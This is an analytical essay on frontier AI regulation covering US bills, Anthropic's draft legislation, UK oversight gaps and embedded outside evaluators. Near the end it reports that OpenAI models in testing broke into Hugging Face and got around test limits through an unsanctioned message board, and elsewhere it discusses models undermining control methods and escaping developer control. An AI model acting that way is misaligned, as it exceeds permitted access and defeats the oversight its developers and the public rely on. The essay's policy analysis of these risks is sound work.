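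### What US officials do without a rule

The US has no licensing law for frontier models, but its officials have blocked one anyway. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's case for mandatory testing, no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. Another company had discovered a way around its safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, as ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports. (ARI is the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

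Under this arrangement, nobody knows what a developer has to show, or to whom. Third Way objects that companies can quit voluntary testing at any time, and that decisions based on relationships look political even when they aren't. Customers also can't tell whether officials cleared a model because the evidence was good.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers and their models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could act against a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's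 control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, with a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had said. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge with no training in AI might therefore have to choose between METR's reading of a test and Anthropic's.

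The judge would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm from failing to block the model. Suppose an order would cost the developer and its users $2 billion, while a release carries a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage from release is $5 billion, so blocking is better, but a judge who weighed only the cost of the order might refuse it. The judge would have heard about the disaster when deciding whether the model met the bill's definition of danger, but a $100 billion disaster counts for no more than a $1 billion one in that decision.

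Anthropic would understandably want a court involved after the order against Fable 5, because a hearing would force officials to give reasons. But a judge can also review an agency's decision afterward, as US courts do with drug approvals. This protects companies from arbitrary orders without making the government prove danger first.

The provisions on evaluators are weaker still. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as this didn't affect their independence. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But Hashim says it has better provisions on company security, failed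 containment and automated AI research than the original version of the rival FRONTIER Act.

### Bills that would give a regulator more power

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require models to meet government safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards.

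Dario Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines another plan, which includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | Who judges | Likely result if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
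| Anthropic's draft | Government shows that the model could cause a listed catastrophe | Federal judge | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer undergoes evaluation, with no binding safety standard | Independent verifiers; government can block | Release, unless officials step in |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer meets government standards | Government evaluators; Commerce Secretary can block | Depends on the standards |
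| MONITOR Act | Developer obtains approval | Regulator, using independent verifiers | No release |
| Amodei's plan | Developer assesses risk and accepts outside testing | Outside evaluators; government can block training | A delay, then a decision |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before both internal use and release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about six months,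 so the first standards might be several models out of date by the time officials finish them.

One advantage of a waiting period is that nobody has to prove anything to start it. Evaluators get two or three months with a model before it can affect its successor. But if they disagree at the end, someone has to decide whether the company may continue, so the plan still needs a burden of proof.

Deadlines can implicitly shift the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. The evaluators couldn't block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it. Suppose CAISI can finish eight evaluations a year on time and developers submit twelve models. Four would reach the public without a result, probably including some of the most complicated,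 which take longest to test. Under the drug rule, by contrast, a company can't start selling while its application is still under review.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should control. Critics who want stricter rules made a similar complaint about the October draft. Hashim thinks the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety, and quotes Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

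Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. The replies show that Anthropic has been fairly consistent and will respond to criticism, but they don't address the provisions on judges and self-certified evaluators.

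Sacks's complaint has some merit, because a company with billions in revenue can afford assessments that might ruin a small competitor. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as the state laws do for their heavier duties. It would also be odd for Anthropic to request a waiting period purely for commercial gain, since the wait would delay its own best models.

A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good, and they are harder to check than who would set the standards and choose the judges. The October draft does badly on both counts. In a September letter, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for the opposite arrangement, in which the government sets binding standards and companies can't refuse independent audits.

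### Britain's missing powers

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. Among other things, nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, developers don't have to supply evidence of safety before release, and the government has no power to halt a model. Filling only one of these gaps would achieve little. A developer couldn't know what its evidence had to show without a definition of acceptable risk, and bad evidence would have no consequences if nobody could stop the release.

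AISI, the government institute that tested GPT-6 Astra, is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

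The committee suggests, among other things, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This could put the burden of proof on companies without requiring an approval system. Under British health and safety law, an employer accused of failing to do everything reasonably practicable has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to keep good risk analyses, since they might need them in court. The rule would work less well for a catastrophe, because a trial comes after the harm.

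Any British rule would also have limited reach. Most advanced models come from companies in the US and China, and the committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A British regulator could keep a company's service out of the country but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While lawmakers debate these proposals, companies have started letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the broader one. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

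Readers may not see the evidence even when there is no veto. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, so readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Payment is a harder problem. In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for years of further work has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding. With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and somebody else could choose the evaluator.

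OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, the AI safety groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks much like contract work.

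Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

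Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can report which of its requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

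Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

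Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

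An approved list can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to. Suppose five of a company's 500 researchers know about a serious flaw, and the company picks 50 researchers at random for its list. The chance that the list includes at least one of the five is about 41 percent. The other researchers could still come forward, but some wouldn't if they knew management would hear about it first.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but insists that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

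OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for evidence that a model is unsafe to release, unless OpenAI delays the release too.

### Should evidence or approval come first?

Evaluators can verify a claim only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are far too vague for that. For example, no observation would refute a claim that risk is "low". A company may report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its training just taught the model to do well on them. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

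Cotra therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, instead of checking a company's argument claim by claim.

Publication would help in three ways. Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Legal and social barriers make it difficult to share that detail privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help develop standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because it would be hard to tell from an overall verdict alone whether an evaluator had investigated thoroughly or had been too friendly to its client.

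The proposal has practical limits, some of which Cotra acknowledges. Investigators have little time, and companies will want to protect their secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Full publication could also help criminals or speed up competitors. Some evidence will therefore have to go only to officials or vetted researchers. They can check an evaluator's work, but their review can't replace open scientific debate.

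Supporters of formal approval have a strong reply: companies decide how much evidence to produce. The coalition that wrote to the Senate argues that voluntary openness extends only as far as companies allow. Under a voluntary system, a company that expects bad results can skip the test and still release the model. Waiting for better science could therefore mean waiting for evidence that nobody has to provide. Drug law suggests that a legal requirement can help. Companies had much more reason to run careful trials after Congress required them in 1962 to provide evidence that new drugs worked.

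But researchers already knew how to run a controlled drug trial in 1962. No equivalent method exists for showing that a powerful model won't try to undermine human control, so a regulator that demanded such proof now might approve arguments it couldn't check. Those approvals could do harm, because customers would trust them. A strict requirement would also face political difficulty, since CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

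The disagreement narrows if the law separates two duties that "burden of proof" often combines, the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. Even without an agreed measure of the chance of losing control, a regulator could refuse permission to any developer that hadn't run specified tests, reported all the results and given evaluators access. The regulator could also demand persuasive proof of narrower claims for which methods exist, such as that a filter stops a stated share of attacks. For the risk of losing control, the developer would have to disclose what it knows and what it couldn't establish, and officials would still have to make a judgement. Cotra also wants shared standards for every company, including internationally, once people know enough to write them.

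### What follows a failed analysis

An analysis can fail because its evidence is too weak or because it shows that the risk is too high. A developer can do more work to strengthen weak evidence, but it shouldn't be able to repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a flawed test by luck, running the test three times raises the chance of at least one pass to about 49 percent. Reviewers therefore need the results of every attempt and an explanation of what changed between them.

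If the analysis is sound for only some uses, the developer can limit the release. For example, it could offer a model with strong hacking skills only to security teams it has vetted, or remove the model's access to the internet. The limit has to match the reason for the failure. Vetting customers reduces the danger from criminals, but it does little to stop the model from causing harm while working for an honest customer.

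A developer might instead keep the model for its own staff. This excludes most malicious users, but a substantial part of the risk can remain. Suppose a public release would create a 10 in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe, with 7 in a million coming from malicious customers, 2 from the model's own actions and 1 from theft of the weights. Keeping the model internal removes the risk from malicious customers and leaves 3 in a million, still above the example limit of 2 in a million.

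The remaining risk could also grow. A company's staff may let a model write security code, run experiments and help train its successor, which gives it more opportunity to do damage than a customer would. If it quietly does poor safety research, the next model may be less safe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from science committee chair Chi Onwurah, notes that they got around the test's limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

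Internal use also gets less scrutiny. Customers can't report problems with a model they have never used, and an evaluator with terms like Transluce's can't publish its findings. A licensing rule that applied only at release, as the MONITOR Act's would, might make this worse by encouraging companies to keep their most worrying models in-house. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment would close that gap. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among Britain's problems.

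If the developer can't show that its own staff can use the model safely, the only option left is to halt. OpenAI has halted its own training, but a company facing strong competition may not do so every time, which is why lawmakers want emergency powers to order a halt. An effective order has to cover internal copies and further training as well as public access. The weights still exist after a halt, so the company has to keep protecting them from theft or delete them.
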